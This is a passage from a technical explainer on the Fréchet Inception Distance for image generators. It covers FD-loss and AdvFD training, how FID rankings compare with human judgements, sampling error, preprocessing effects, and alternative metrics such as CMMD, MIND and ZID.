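FD-loss also doesn't measure whether an image matches the class the user requested. According to *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026), it matches the distribution of all images together, not the distribution for each class. If a generator swapped the images it produces for "dog" and "truck", the loss would stay the same. The generator therefore has to learn which images go with which label in earlier training.

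### From class averages to an FID of 0.72

FD-loss, with Inception-v3 as the only feature network, lowered the FID of the largest pMF model from 2.29 to 0.72, less than half the FID of held-out photographs.

Yang and colleagues also applied it to JiT, a diffusion model that normally removes noise in 50 steps. They ran the model once, on pure noise, and used its first output as the finished image. JiT-L, the middle of three sizes, had an FID of 2.59 with 50 steps and 291.59 with one.

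Those first guesses should be close to averages. Pure noise contains no information about which picture to make, so a model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of all the training images in the class. An FID near 292 suggests that FID penalises such averages heavily. The averages vary far less than photographs do, and an averaged image of a thousand different dogs probably has features unlike those of any dog.

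After training with FD-loss, JiT-L had an FID of 0.77 when generating images in one step, and 0.73 after a longer training run. The largest JiT reached 0.72. This training used no real images, and all its information about photographs came from a stored mean and covariance matrix for each feature network.

Chen optimised the same two statistics and got noise. This is probably because Chen started from noise and could change every pixel of 512 images separately, while FD-loss starts from a network already trained to generate images and can change them only through the weights they share. If so, much of the realism of the FD-loss results comes from the earlier training.

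Other researchers have adopted the method. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (2026) uses it to improve autoregressive image generators, substantially lowering their FIDs without adding steps to image generation.

### Better images and better scores

Yang and colleagues report that FD-loss improved pMF-B's images with every feature network they tried. The newer networks were ConvNeXt, an image classifier; DINOv2; MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures; and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained to match images with text. The CLIP column, scaled like the six-network score, is an independent check because they never trained on CLIP features.

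| Networks used in training | FID | Six-network score | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |

FID and CLIP distance rank the generators trained on a single network in opposite orders. Yang and colleagues at least partly agree with the CLIP order. They found that the model with the lowest FID did not have the best images and that newer networks gave objects better structure. Part of SigLIP's advantage could come from its similarity to CLIP. MAE is better evidence because it learned without text, and training a generator on it still cut the CLIP distance by 43%.

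Training on Inception-v3 lowered the Inception distance by 76% but the CLIP distance by only 10%. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found similarly uneven reductions, 66% and 4%, without changing the generator. Most of the improvement in FID may therefore reflect a better match to ImageNet classes, although Yang and colleagues found that the images looked better than before.

Their human study supports the version trained on SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE together. Seventeen people cast 2,929 votes between pairs of image grids and preferred the trained models to the originals in all three families tested, though they still preferred real photographs to the best generator. The study did not include models trained on Inception-v3 alone, so only the researchers' own inspection supports the claim that those look better.

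For JiT, training on Inception-v3 alone had a cost. The table compares the original models, using 50 steps, with the trained ones, using one.

| Model | FID, original | FID, trained | Six-network score, original | Six-network score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 3.71 | 0.76 | 15.65 | 22.48 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 0.73 | 10.73 | 12.75 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 0.72 | 7.66 | 10.18 |

All three models scored much better than the originals on FID but worse on the six-network score. Training on the three networks together improved both scores at every size. The two scores did not conflict for pMF, perhaps because it could already produce good images in one step, while JiT had to learn to do so from the Inception statistics alone.

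### AdvFD and features that change during training

*AdvFD* uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for cases where the distance used for training keeps improving while the images, or the distances computed with other networks, stagnate or get worse. In its clearest example, Gao, Zhou and colleagues left the generator unchanged and added a single noise pattern, learned only to lower FID, to every pMF-B image. The noise was plainly visible, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56.

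The same effect appeared in ordinary training. When JiT-B was trained on Inception-v3 features, the Inception distance fell by 29.4% between steps 50,000 and 75,000, while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%.

Their remedy adds a feature network that keeps changing. It starts as a copy of Inception-v3 and trains in alternation with the generator. The generator is trained to reduce the Fréchet distance between real and generated images, both in this network's features and in those of three fixed networks, SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE. The changing network is trained to maximise that distance in its own features. A GAN's discriminator has a similar role, but it usually scores each image, whereas here the usual Fréchet formula compares the means and covariances of the network's features.

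The changing network could increase the Fréchet distance just by making its features larger, without revealing any new difference between the images. Multiplying every feature by c multiplies the distance by c². AdvFD prevents this by whitening, which shifts and rescales the features so that those of real images have mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. This cancels any uniform scaling of the features. Without whitening, JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69 and its images degraded badly.

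Features that change can reveal differences that fixed features miss. In the earlier example, the real feature is −1 or +1, and the stretched averages are −1.41, 0 or +1.41. Both sets have the same mean and variance. If the network learned to output the square of this feature, real images would always give 1 and the stretched averages would give 0 or 2. The standard deviations would then be 0 and 1, so the Fréchet distance would be 1 instead of 0, even before whitening. But AdvFD's network changes slowly from its starting point, so it may never learn the feature that would expose a given fault.

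The held-out score below is the average of the scaled distances for ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which were not used in training. FD-loss here uses the three fixed networks.

| Model | FID, FD-loss | FID, AdvFD | Held-out score, FD-loss | Held-out score, AdvFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 0.77 | 0.73 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
| pMF-L | 0.78 | 0.77 | 2.72 | 2.57 |
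| pMF-H | 0.77 | 0.74 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

AdvFD lowered the held-out score by 29% to 41% for JiT, but by only about 6% or 7% for these two pMF models. All the held-out scores are still well above 1, the score of real photographs. The evidence that the images look better consists of sample pictures, in which Gao and colleagues see cleaner textures and fewer artefacts.

Two control experiments on JiT-B test whether changing the features matters. When Gao and colleagues added the extra network but kept it fixed, the held-out score was 8.71, slightly worse than the 8.45 from FD-loss. This supports their view that the problem is using fixed features, and that Inception-v3 is a suitable starting point if it can change. Training with FD-loss for as long as AdvFD takes gave a held-out score of 8.63, so longer training did not help. FID also rose in that run, from 1.00 to 1.71, so the run is not an example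 of Fréchet hacking.

They also tried adding conventional critics that rate realism. One of these, PatchGAN, lowered FID to 0.90 but raised the held-out score to 8.90. Another, based on a method called DMD, lowered the held-out score to 6.75 but raised FID to 1.77. Of the options tested, only AdvFD improved both scores.

*Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) keeps the feature networks fixed and describes the distribution of their features in more detail. Its method, MGFlow, therefore addresses the limits of means and covariances, whereas AdvFD addresses the limits of the features. The faces selected by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suggest that a better description alone is not enough, because even a kernel sensitive to every moment failed to expose them.

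### When a lower FID stops meaning better images

Optimising FID improves images as long as the easiest ways to lower it also make the images better. A generator that produces smears can lower its FID a great deal by learning to draw objects. Once it draws them well, small changes in texture or in how many images show seat belts may lower FID more easily than correcting a misshapen hand.

This agrees with how Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend using FID. They consider it reliable for detecting failed training runs and tracking progress during training, and they find that improvements in FID from adjusting a model's settings usually correspond to better images. They trust it less for comparing architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better.

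How aggressively a generator is optimised matters as much as its quality. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times their usual learning rate. The model reached an Inception Score of 660 and an FID of 2.09, compared with 232 and 1.68 for held-out photographs. Its images had obvious artefacts and unnatural colours, and its six-network score worsened from 13.70 to 50.66. At the usual learning rate, the same generator reached a much lower FID without this damage.

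No single FID marks the point where optimisation stops helping. The added noise pattern made images worse at an FID of 2.56, which is higher than the FID of real photographs. Yet people preferred the images of models trained on three networks, whose FIDs were below 1. A growing gap between the optimised distance and one not used in training or model selection is a more useful warning. The second distance should come from a very different kind of network. ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, would also have shown much of the false improvement in the selected faces.

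Newer features have the same limits. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) trained a generator to match DINOv2 features until the distance for its images was almost equal to that for real images. The generated lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but the generated typewriter's keys were still implausibly arranged.

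## ImageNet rankings and human judgement

Few developers train a generator directly on FID, but most use it to choose between versions and to compare their work with other people's. In the best-known comparison, on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, more than half of recent generators have a better FID than real photographs, but people still prefer the photographs. A difference of less than one FID point between two unrelated generators is weak evidence about which makes better images.

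### Generators that score better than photographs

Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 images from each published generator and scored them all with the same code. ImageNet's held-out photographs had an FID of 1.68. Excluding generators trained with FD-loss, 12 of the 22 entries had a lower FID than the photographs, and one tied. The table also gives the six-network score, on which the held-out photographs score 1.

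| Source of images | FID | Six-network score |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 3.57 |
| RAE-XL | 1.16 | 3.26 |
| REPA-E | 1.17 | 3.04 |
| Drifting-L | 1.53 | 10.92 |
| iMF-XL, one step | 1.82 | 8.39 |
| PixNerd-XL | 2.10 | 5.01 |
| JiT-L | 2.59 | 10.73 |

The same three generators lead by both FID and the six-network score, but the rankings differ more further down. Drifting-L is ninth of 22 by FID and last by the six-network score, while PixNerd-XL is 18th by FID and sixth by the six-network score. The rank correlation over all 22 entries is about 0.65, even though Inception-v3 is one of the six networks.

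A generator can score below the held-out photographs' 1.68 without anything having gone wrong. Vashist and colleagues drew 50,000 training photographs evenly from all classes, and these had an FID of 0.76, nearly all of it sampling error. A generator that reproduced the training distribution perfectly should score about the same. The other 0.9 or so of the held-out photographs' score must come from differences between them and the training photographs. One likely source is that Inception-v3 learned from the training photographs, so it may give new ones slightly different features. A generator with an FID of 1.2 matches the training set's mean and covariance better than new photographs do, and it can do this even if its images look less real.

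In a human study by Yang and colleagues, voters preferred photographs to the output of all three generators compared with them. Each voter saw two three-by-three grids of images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side. The most successful of the three generators was pMF-H after training with FD-loss, with an FID of 0.77.

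Grids make a generator's faults easier to notice. If one in ten generated images has an obvious flaw, a grid of nine has a 61% chance of containing at least one flawed image. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* criticised an earlier study for using grids, because a single image can decide a person's judgement of the whole set. People might find it harder to tell the best generators' images from photographs when they see one image at a time.

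### Pairs that FID and other measures order differently

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues compared 32 entries on ImageNet, using 100,000 images from each. They were arguing for their own metric, Chamfer distance, a pair of nearest-neighbour distances they use to measure fidelity and coverage. Lower is better in every column of the table.

| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | Fidelity distance | Coverage distance |
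|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 139 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| Priming-L | 0.93 | 88 | 60.66 | 54.09 |

Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 both generate an image in one step. Drifting-L has the lower FID but does worse on every other measure in the comparison, including precision and recall. Vashist and colleagues also looked at single classes, such as cheeseburgers and hot-air balloons, and in the ones they show, iMF-XL/2's images were closer to real ones.

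Yang and colleagues' results support this reversal. In their tests Drifting-L again had the lower FID, 1.53 against 1.82, but its Fréchet distance was larger when computed with each of the five other networks. Both groups were proposing their own metrics, so neither was neutral, but the two metrics work differently. One of the few measures that favored Drifting-L was precision, at 0.79 against 0.78, and it was computed on features from Inception-v3, the same network FID uses.

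StyleGAN-XL is a GAN, and DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion model that removes noise in 250 steps. FID ranks them in the same order as the other measures but gives them almost equal scores. They differ by only 0.17 in FID but by 18 points in fidelity, more than half the fidelity range across all 32 entries.

The comparison between DiT-XL/2 and Priming-L, the one-step generator from *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, is less clear. Priming-L has less than half the FID of DiT-XL/2. Vashist and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that fast generators still trail slower ones, because Priming-L is worse on both fidelity and coverage. But the coverage scores differ by only 0.18, and Priming-L does better on the DINOv2 distance and on recall. DiT-XL/2 probably makes more realistic images, but it is hard to conclude more than that.

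All the measures in this table that contradict FID use DINOv2 features, so they are not independent. If DINOv2 favoured diffusion models, they could all be wrong. Human ratings are the best way to determine which network is more reliable.

### What 207,000 human judgements showed

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) is the main study of this kind. It used 100,000 images from each of 41 generators (13 for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet, 9 for FFHQ faces and 8 for bedrooms) and excluded any generator trained on images outside its own dataset. More than 1,000 paid participants made about 207,000 judgements, roughly 5,000 per generator.

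In each trial, a participant saw one image, either from a generator or from its training set, and decided whether it was real or fake. The researchers measured the error rate, the share of images that people classified wrongly. A higher rate means more convincing images, and random guessing would give a rate of 50%. Within each dataset, the differences in error rate between most of the generators were statistically significant.

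The researchers then compared the error rates with 17 metrics. On CIFAR-10, some metrics computed on Inception-v3 features agreed well with people. On the three datasets with larger images, none of the common metrics correlated strongly with the error rate.

The threshold for a "strong" correlation was at least 0.5 in size and statistically significant. With only 11 generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be significant, and with 8 it has to reach about 0.71. FID could therefore have been moderately related to human judgement on ImageNet and still have failed the test. The study gives better evidence that FID makes a particular kind of mistake, which shows up when the generators are grouped by type:

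| Dataset | Types of generator, most convincing first |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion; GANs; VAEs; normalising flows |
| ImageNet | Diffusion; GANs and transformers (no significant difference) |
| Bedrooms | Diffusion; GANs, transformers and consistency models (no significant difference) |
| Faces | GANs, diffusion and transformers (no significant difference); VAEs |

Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet GANs often had lower FIDs. The researchers considered several innocent explanations for this:

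- Diffusion models might produce less varied images, which FID would rightly penalise. But GigaGAN had a better FID than most of the ImageNet diffusion models, although the variety within its classes was further from that of the training data.
- People might mistake unusual real photographs for fakes, and so undervalue varied generators. An average of 13 people had judged each real image, and the researchers found no sign that the rarer ones fooled them more.
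- The best diffusion models might be copying photographs. On ImageNet, fewer than 0.5% of the images from DiT-XL-2 closely reconstructed a training image.

The remaining possible explanation was the feature network, so the researchers adapted the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to map which parts of a picture most affected the Fréchet distance. With Inception-v3, the distance depended on a few regions instead of the whole scene, even for ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and classes, had the same problem. With DINOv2, the important areas usually covered the main objects and the overall structure of the picture.

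Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 largely removed the disagreement with human judgements. Large versions of CLIP and MAE also matched those judgements much better than Inception-v3 did, while SwAV did relatively poorly.

The Fréchet distance, its version corrected for sample size, and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically when computed on features from the same network. So for these 41 ordinary generators, the choice of network mattered far more than the choice of formula. A kernel distance on Inception-v3 features would have undervalued the diffusion models too.

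Human ratings are also incomplete, because a person who sees one image at a time can't judge variety. The study includes DiT at two levels of guidance, which makes images match their class more strongly but reduces variety. The strongly guided version fooled more people but had a worse DINOv2 distance, as expected if the distance also takes variety into account. Leaderboards may also leave out the most realistic images a model can make, because most published comparisons, including the 2023 study and the one by Yang and colleagues, run generators at the settings with the lowest FID.

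### Sampling error

Chong and Forsyth had warned that FID's sampling error differs between generators, so one could beat another only because its error was smaller. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters on ImageNet in October 2026. They estimated a reference value for each of seven generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models, from 300,000 images and corrected it for sampling error. They then computed the ordinary FID from smaller sets of new images.

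| Images per generator | Average error in FID | Standard deviation across the seven generators |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.13 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

The error is large but almost the same for every generator. Judging by the standard deviation, the errors of two generators would typically differ by about 0.04 with 50,000 images and 0.19 with 10,000. Sampling error alone should therefore rarely reverse a gap of 0.1 when both samples have 50,000 images. The warning still matters for small samples, and possibly for generators that differ from each other more than these seven do.

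Unequal samples are a bigger problem. Thirteen generators appear in the comparisons of both Yang and colleagues, who used 50,000 images, and Vashist and colleagues, who used 100,000. Here are five of them:

| Generator | FID, 50,000 images | FID, 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 1.63 |
| JiT-H | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| iMF-XL | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Drifting-L | 1.53 | 1.24 |
| pMF-H with FD-loss on Inception-v3 | 0.72 | 0.39 |

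For all thirteen, the second score is lower by between 0.28 and 0.39. Doubling the sample should halve the sampling error, which would lower the score by about 0.31, so sample size accounts for most of the difference between the two leaderboards. With the same number of images, JiT-H scores 1.97 and the held-out photographs score 1.68. Comparing JiT-H's larger-sample score of 1.65 with the photographs' 1.68 would wrongly suggest that it had beaten real photographs.

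In the last row, FID has little room left to improve. If the error halves between the two columns, an unlimited sample would give 2 × 0.39 − 0.72, or about 0.06. In that case, nearly all of the 0.72 on the leaderboard is sampling error, and a developer would learn almost nothing about this model's images by lowering its FID further.

The same arithmetic can correct an FID without drawing more images. Suppose a researcher has N images and computes FID on one third of them and again on the other two thirds. If the error is a/n for n images, the two scores are off by 3a/N and 3a/(2N). Doubling the larger set's score and subtracting the smaller set's score cancels the error. This is a two-point version of Chong and Forsyth's correction.

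Chen and colleagues extend Chong and Forsyth's correction to errors that also depend on 1/n², which makes it as accurate with 10,000 images as the original is with 50,000. Another of their methods does best with 50,000 images, reducing the average error from 0.63 to 0.08, but fails badly with 10,000. All the corrections took about two seconds or less. They make scores from different sample sizes easier to compare, but would seldom change a ranking based on samples of equal size, because the error was nearly the same for all seven generators.

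### Resizing and compression

Researchers usually have to shrink real photographs before they compute the reference statistics, and the choice of resizing method can affect FID more than the choice of generator. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* compared filters for reducing the FFHQ face photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels across. The same StyleGAN2-ADA generator had an FID 1.0 higher with a box filter, which averages blocks of pixels, than with the smoother Lanczos filter. On ImageNet, changing from bicubic to Lanczos filtering made little difference.

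They also found that papers prepare ImageNet inconsistently and often do not describe the steps. They cropped each photograph to a central square and then shrank it with a bicubic filter. They used 50,000 training photographs as the reference instead of all 1.3 million, which raised most of the FIDs slightly but left the ranking unchanged.

File format also affects FID. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2022) saved a generator's images as JPEGs, which discard some fine detail, and its FID improved from 4.00 to 3.48. Compression can improve the score by giving generated images the same faint artefacts as reference photographs already stored as JPEGs, even though it cannot make a picture more faithful to what it shows.

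Much of this error should cancel if a researcher evaluates every generator the same way, but it does not when a paper copies a competitor's FID from an earlier publication.

### How large a difference to trust

The results of Vashist and colleagues allow a rough test. Leaving out the four entries trained with FD-loss, their comparison has 28 entries and 375 pairs with different FIDs. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 is a reasonable check on the order of each pair, given how well it agreed with people in 2023. Counting the pairs gives:

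| Difference in FID | Pairs | Pairs in the same order on DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | 135 | 57% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 82 | 61% |
| 1 to 2 | 72 | 82% |
| 2 or more | 86 | 94% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a difference of less than one point is only slightly informative. A difference of two points is usually but not always reliable. For example, RAR-XL, an autoregressive model, has an FID of 1.19 and DiT-XL/2 with only 50 steps has 3.36, yet DiT is better on all five other measures. The percentages are a guide for this leaderboard and not a general rule, because they would change with a different selection of generators and because DINOv2 is sometimes wrong too.

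FID does much better at comparing versions of one model. The 28 entries include five families whose members differ only in size or number of steps, such as DiT with 50, 125 and 250 steps. In all 19 pairs within these families, FID and the DINOv2 distance rank the two models in the same order, even for iMF-L and iMF-XL, whose FIDs differ by only 0.10. This supports the advice of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to trust FID more for tracking and tuning a model than for comparing architectures. If two generators make similar kinds of mistakes, Inception-v3 will probably fail to detect the same ones in both.

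The agreement breaks down when someone optimises a model for Inception-v3 itself, as in the FD-loss experiments on JiT. In this comparison, that training raised JiT-H's DINOv2 distance from 80 to 124 and worsened its fidelity and coverage.

The 5% threshold that Bai and colleagues suggested for new records is too low for comparing different kinds of generator on ImageNet in 2026. Drifting-L's FID is 16% lower than iMF-XL/2's, but the other measures still favour iMF-XL/2.

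Despite this, FID is worth computing. It is cheap: on one graphics processor, Vashist and colleagues needed about ten seconds to compare 50,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones once they had the features. Almost every paper since 2017 reports it, so a developer can place a new model roughly among the old ones. It also separates poor generators from good ones. BigGAN, from 2018, has an FID of 6.67 in this comparison, higher than every other entry except the one-step version of IMM. (IMM's 8.11 is a mistake in the other direction, since its images are visibly more varied than BigGAN's and its DINOv2 distance is about half as large.)

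A benchmark user can make an FID more informative by reporting a few other things with it:

- the score of held-out photographs, computed with the same code and the same number of images
- the number of images, the reference set, the resizing filter, the file format and the guidance setting
- the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 or another network that the developers did not use for training or for choosing a model
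- separate measures of fidelity and coverage

A claim that one generator's images look better than another's also needs a comparison by people who do not know which generator made which image. If people prefer one generator 55% of the time, about 800 independent votes are enough to detect the preference in four tests out of five. Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes for six comparisons, an average of fewer than 500 each, which is enough to detect a clear preference but could miss a slight one.

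## Whether replacement metrics reject the same outputs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for FID, each meant to fix a particular fault. We can check whether they also reject the outputs that FID accepts by applying each one to four test cases:

- **Noise:** Chen's noise images, optimised until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of photographs.
- **Averages:** outputs whose feature vectors are each the average of two real images' feature vectors.
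- **Cancelling mixtures:** mixtures of generators whose errors offset each other, such as the two-humped mixture that matched a bell curve's mean and variance.
- **Copies:** stored training photographs.

Almost all of these metrics have trouble rejecting copies of training photographs. A large random set of different training photographs is a sample from the real distribution, so any metric that only compares the generated and real distributions has to give it a good score.

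### KID and FDr^k

Chen notes that KID is zero for any two distributions whose first three moments match. It therefore gives the two-humped mixture a perfect score. KID also failed to separate Chen's noise images from photographs.

Averages have too little variance, but KID gives this error very little weight because its kernel divides the products of features by 2,048. If CIFAR-10's total feature variance of about 190 is spread over roughly 50 directions, pair averages would have a KID of around 0.0002, while the best face generator trained by Bińkowski and colleagues had a KID of 0.013. In a simulation with 100-dimensional bell curves and 1,000 samples per set, Chen made one curve 5% narrower. A test based on KID detected the change in 8% of trials, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms, while FID detected it in 75%.

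FDr^k generalizes the six-network score in the comparisons above to k feature networks. For each network, Yang and colleagues divide the Fréchet distance between generated and training images by the distance between held-out photographs and training images, then average the ratios.

Matching the mean and covariance in one network now helps very little. Before training with FD-loss, the generator pMF-B had these ratios:

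| Network | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.98 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 |
| MAE | 13.81 |
| CLIP | 23.30 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 |
| Average (FDr^k) | 13.70 |

If the Inception ratio were zero, the average would fall only to 13.37. But CLIP and SigLIP, the two networks trained with text, contribute two-thirds of the total, so the score depends heavily on what they measure.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FDr^k still compares only means and covariances. A mixture whose errors cancel in all six networks would therefore score almost perfectly, although such a mixture is harder to construct than one whose errors cancel in a single network.

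Both FDr^k and FID give poor scores to blurry class averages. JiT-L's one-step first guesses, which should be close to such averages, had an FID of 291.59 and an FDr^k of 214.75, compared with an FDr^k of 10.73 for the usual 50 steps. These results don't show how either metric would score images with averaged features.

Copied training photographs should score below 1. With Inception-v3, training photographs have an FID of 0.76 and held-out ones have an FID of 1.68, a ratio of about 0.45.

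### CMMD

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which changes both the network and the formula. It uses CLIP embeddings and has the same structure as KID, with a Gaussian kernel in place of the cubic one:

k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²), with σ = 10

They multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. As their four bell curves moved apart, this distance rose from 0 to 244.9, while the Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0.

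CMMD also has direct support from human ratings. Jayasumana and colleagues used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines its pictures in steps, and compared the full model with a version they stopped early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people rated the pair of images.

| Measure | Full model | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
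| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

FID and KID favoured the version that people rejected. CMMD also tracked image quality better when the researchers damaged the full model's images. They encoded each image with an image compressor, gave each code a 20% chance of being randomly replaced, and decoded the result. The images looked clearly worse, but FID improved to 18.02, while CMMD worsened to 1.190.

The human study compares only two versions of one model and does not show whether the network or the kernel made the difference. The larger study of 41 generators suggests that the network did, since changing the formula hardly affected the rankings.

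There is also a reason to doubt that the kernel adds much. Programs often rescale CLIP embeddings to length 1. If CMMD uses such embeddings, no two of them can be more than 2 apart, so with σ = 10 the kernel is always between 0.98 and 1. Over such a narrow range it is almost a straight-line function of the squared distance, and the formula reduces to approximately:

CMMD ≈ 10 × (squared distance between the two mean embeddings)

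Differences in spread or shape would then have very little effect. Suppose two typical photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a generator could produce images whose embeddings were averages of two real ones, rescaled to length 1. The mean of these embeddings would be about 15% longer than the mean of the real ones, giving a CMMD of 0.12, far better than Muse's 0.721. A mixture of generators whose mean embeddings are off in opposite directions would also score near zero. These are calculations, not test results. A smaller σ would make the metric more sensitive to shape.

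Chen's noise images would probably get a poor CMMD, because they were optimised using only Inception features. The same method applied to CLIP features might well produce noise images with a good CMMD, but Jayasumana and colleagues did not test this.

### MIND

MIND, which Berthet and colleagues proposed in May 2026, returns to Inception features but compares more than their moments. The calculation has four steps:

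1. Choose a random direction in feature space and project every image's features onto it, which leaves one number per image.
2. Sort the real and generated numbers separately.
3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 directions, take the average, and multiply by three times the number of features to bring the values close to those of FID.

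With unlimited samples and directions, MIND is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The stretched averages at −1.41, 0 and +1.41 had a Fréchet distance of 0 but have a MIND of about 1.8.

However, a positive score can still be too small to matter. In the two-humped example, each generator alone has a MIND of 2.40, and their equal mixture has a MIND of about 0.04, calculated numerically. Mixing therefore removes 98% of the MIND distance, while FID falls to zero.

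The difference may be even harder to detect with 2,048 features. A random projection is a weighted sum of many features, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve however the individual features are distributed. Two sets with the same mean and covariance would then have similar projections in most directions.

Berthet and colleagues tested how well MIND resists moment matching. They took 4,096 copies of one image and altered each imperceptibly so that the mean and covariance of the set's features approached those of the real data. The table shows how much of each distance remained after these changes.

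| Metric | Share remaining |
|---|---|
| MIND | 31.1% |
| Gaussian-kernel distance | 12.2% |
| FID | 11.2% |

MIND held up best, as the paper emphasises, though the paper also says that the attack affects it. MIND's score fell by more than two-thirds even though the set still looked like one picture repeated 4,096 times, which is a serious failure.

Averages have too little spread in every direction, so MIND should penalise them. For pair averages with bell-shaped projections, MIND's formula gives 26% of the total variance, against 8.6% for FID. Small losses of variety are harder to detect. When Chen shrank 200 real CIFAR-10 features by 5% towards their mean, a test based on MIND detected the change in 18% of trials, and one based on FID in 8%.

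### ZID

ZID, which Chen proposed in August 2026 as both a score and a statistical test, detected the same shrinkage in 97% of trials. It pools the real and generated features and measures the similarity of every pair within each set. It then shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the true labels should give a result typical of the shuffled ones.

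Two patterns indicate that the sets differ. If the images within each set are more similar to one another than after shuffling, the sets lie in different places. If only the generated images are unusually similar, they vary too little, and the opposite pattern means they vary too much. ZID tests for both patterns with three measures of similarity, one based on the ranking of neighbours and two on Gaussian kernels of different widths. It combines the six results so that one strong result is enough for a high score.

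ZID did well on three of the four test cases or close substitutes for them:

- The noise images scored 17.2 and held-out photographs 0.86. None of 499 shuffles gave the noise a score that high. The wider kernel indicated too little spread and the narrower one too much, so ZID reported no direction.
- A two-peaked set that matched the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10 features, much like a cancelling mixture, had a median score of 84.3 with 2,000 samples. Real features scored 0.32. FID gave the two almost equal scores.
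- The 5% shrinkage is much milder than the 29% loss of standard deviation in pair averages, so ZID should detect those easily.

Copies are harder to detect. Chen replaced some of the features in a set with slightly altered repeats of others from the same set, then restored the mean and covariance. The rank correlation between the share of repeats and the score was between 0.86 and 0.97 for ZID, but never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value for FID. ZID would not catch a generator that stores many different photographs this way, because its outputs would not repeat often enough. It might still flag the copies if the reference set contains the same photographs, because it also penalizes unusually close matches between the sets, but Chen did not test that case.

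In Chen's comparison of eight kinds of change, ZID was the only method that detected every one in at least 70% of trials. Specialised methods were better at detecting some of them, and FID was better at detecting missing classes. ZID's test also rejected every BigGAN and DiT sample, which is correct but does not help a developer choose between the two models. The developer has to compare their ZID scores instead, which requires using the same sample size, network and reference for both. The evidence so far comes from the paper that proposes ZID.

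### Precision, recall, density and coverage

The remaining metrics use each image's neighbours to measure fidelity and coverage separately. Precision and recall use the balls described earlier, each centred on an image and extending to its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image.

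In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that precision and recall could fail to show that two identical distributions match and were sensitive to outliers. They proposed density and coverage instead. Density is the average number of balls around real images that contain each generated image, divided by k, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated image.

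Vashist and colleagues constructed two small sets of points, with none in common, on which all four metrics fail. The "real" set is the five corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. The "generated" set is the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, turned by 36 degrees and enlarged by a factor of 1.118.

With k = 1, the balls around the real corners have a radius of 1.176, the length of the pentagon's side. The centre is 1 away from every corner, so it falls inside all five balls. Each outer point is 0.664 away from its two nearest corners and falls inside their balls. Precision and coverage are therefore both 1.00, and density is (5 + 5 × 2)/6 = 2.50. The balls around the generated points have a radius of 1.118 and contain all the real corners, so recall is also 1.00.

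The Fréchet distance is 0.00 because the sets have the same mean and sample covariance. KID is also practically zero, because the pentagons' symmetry makes all third moments zero.

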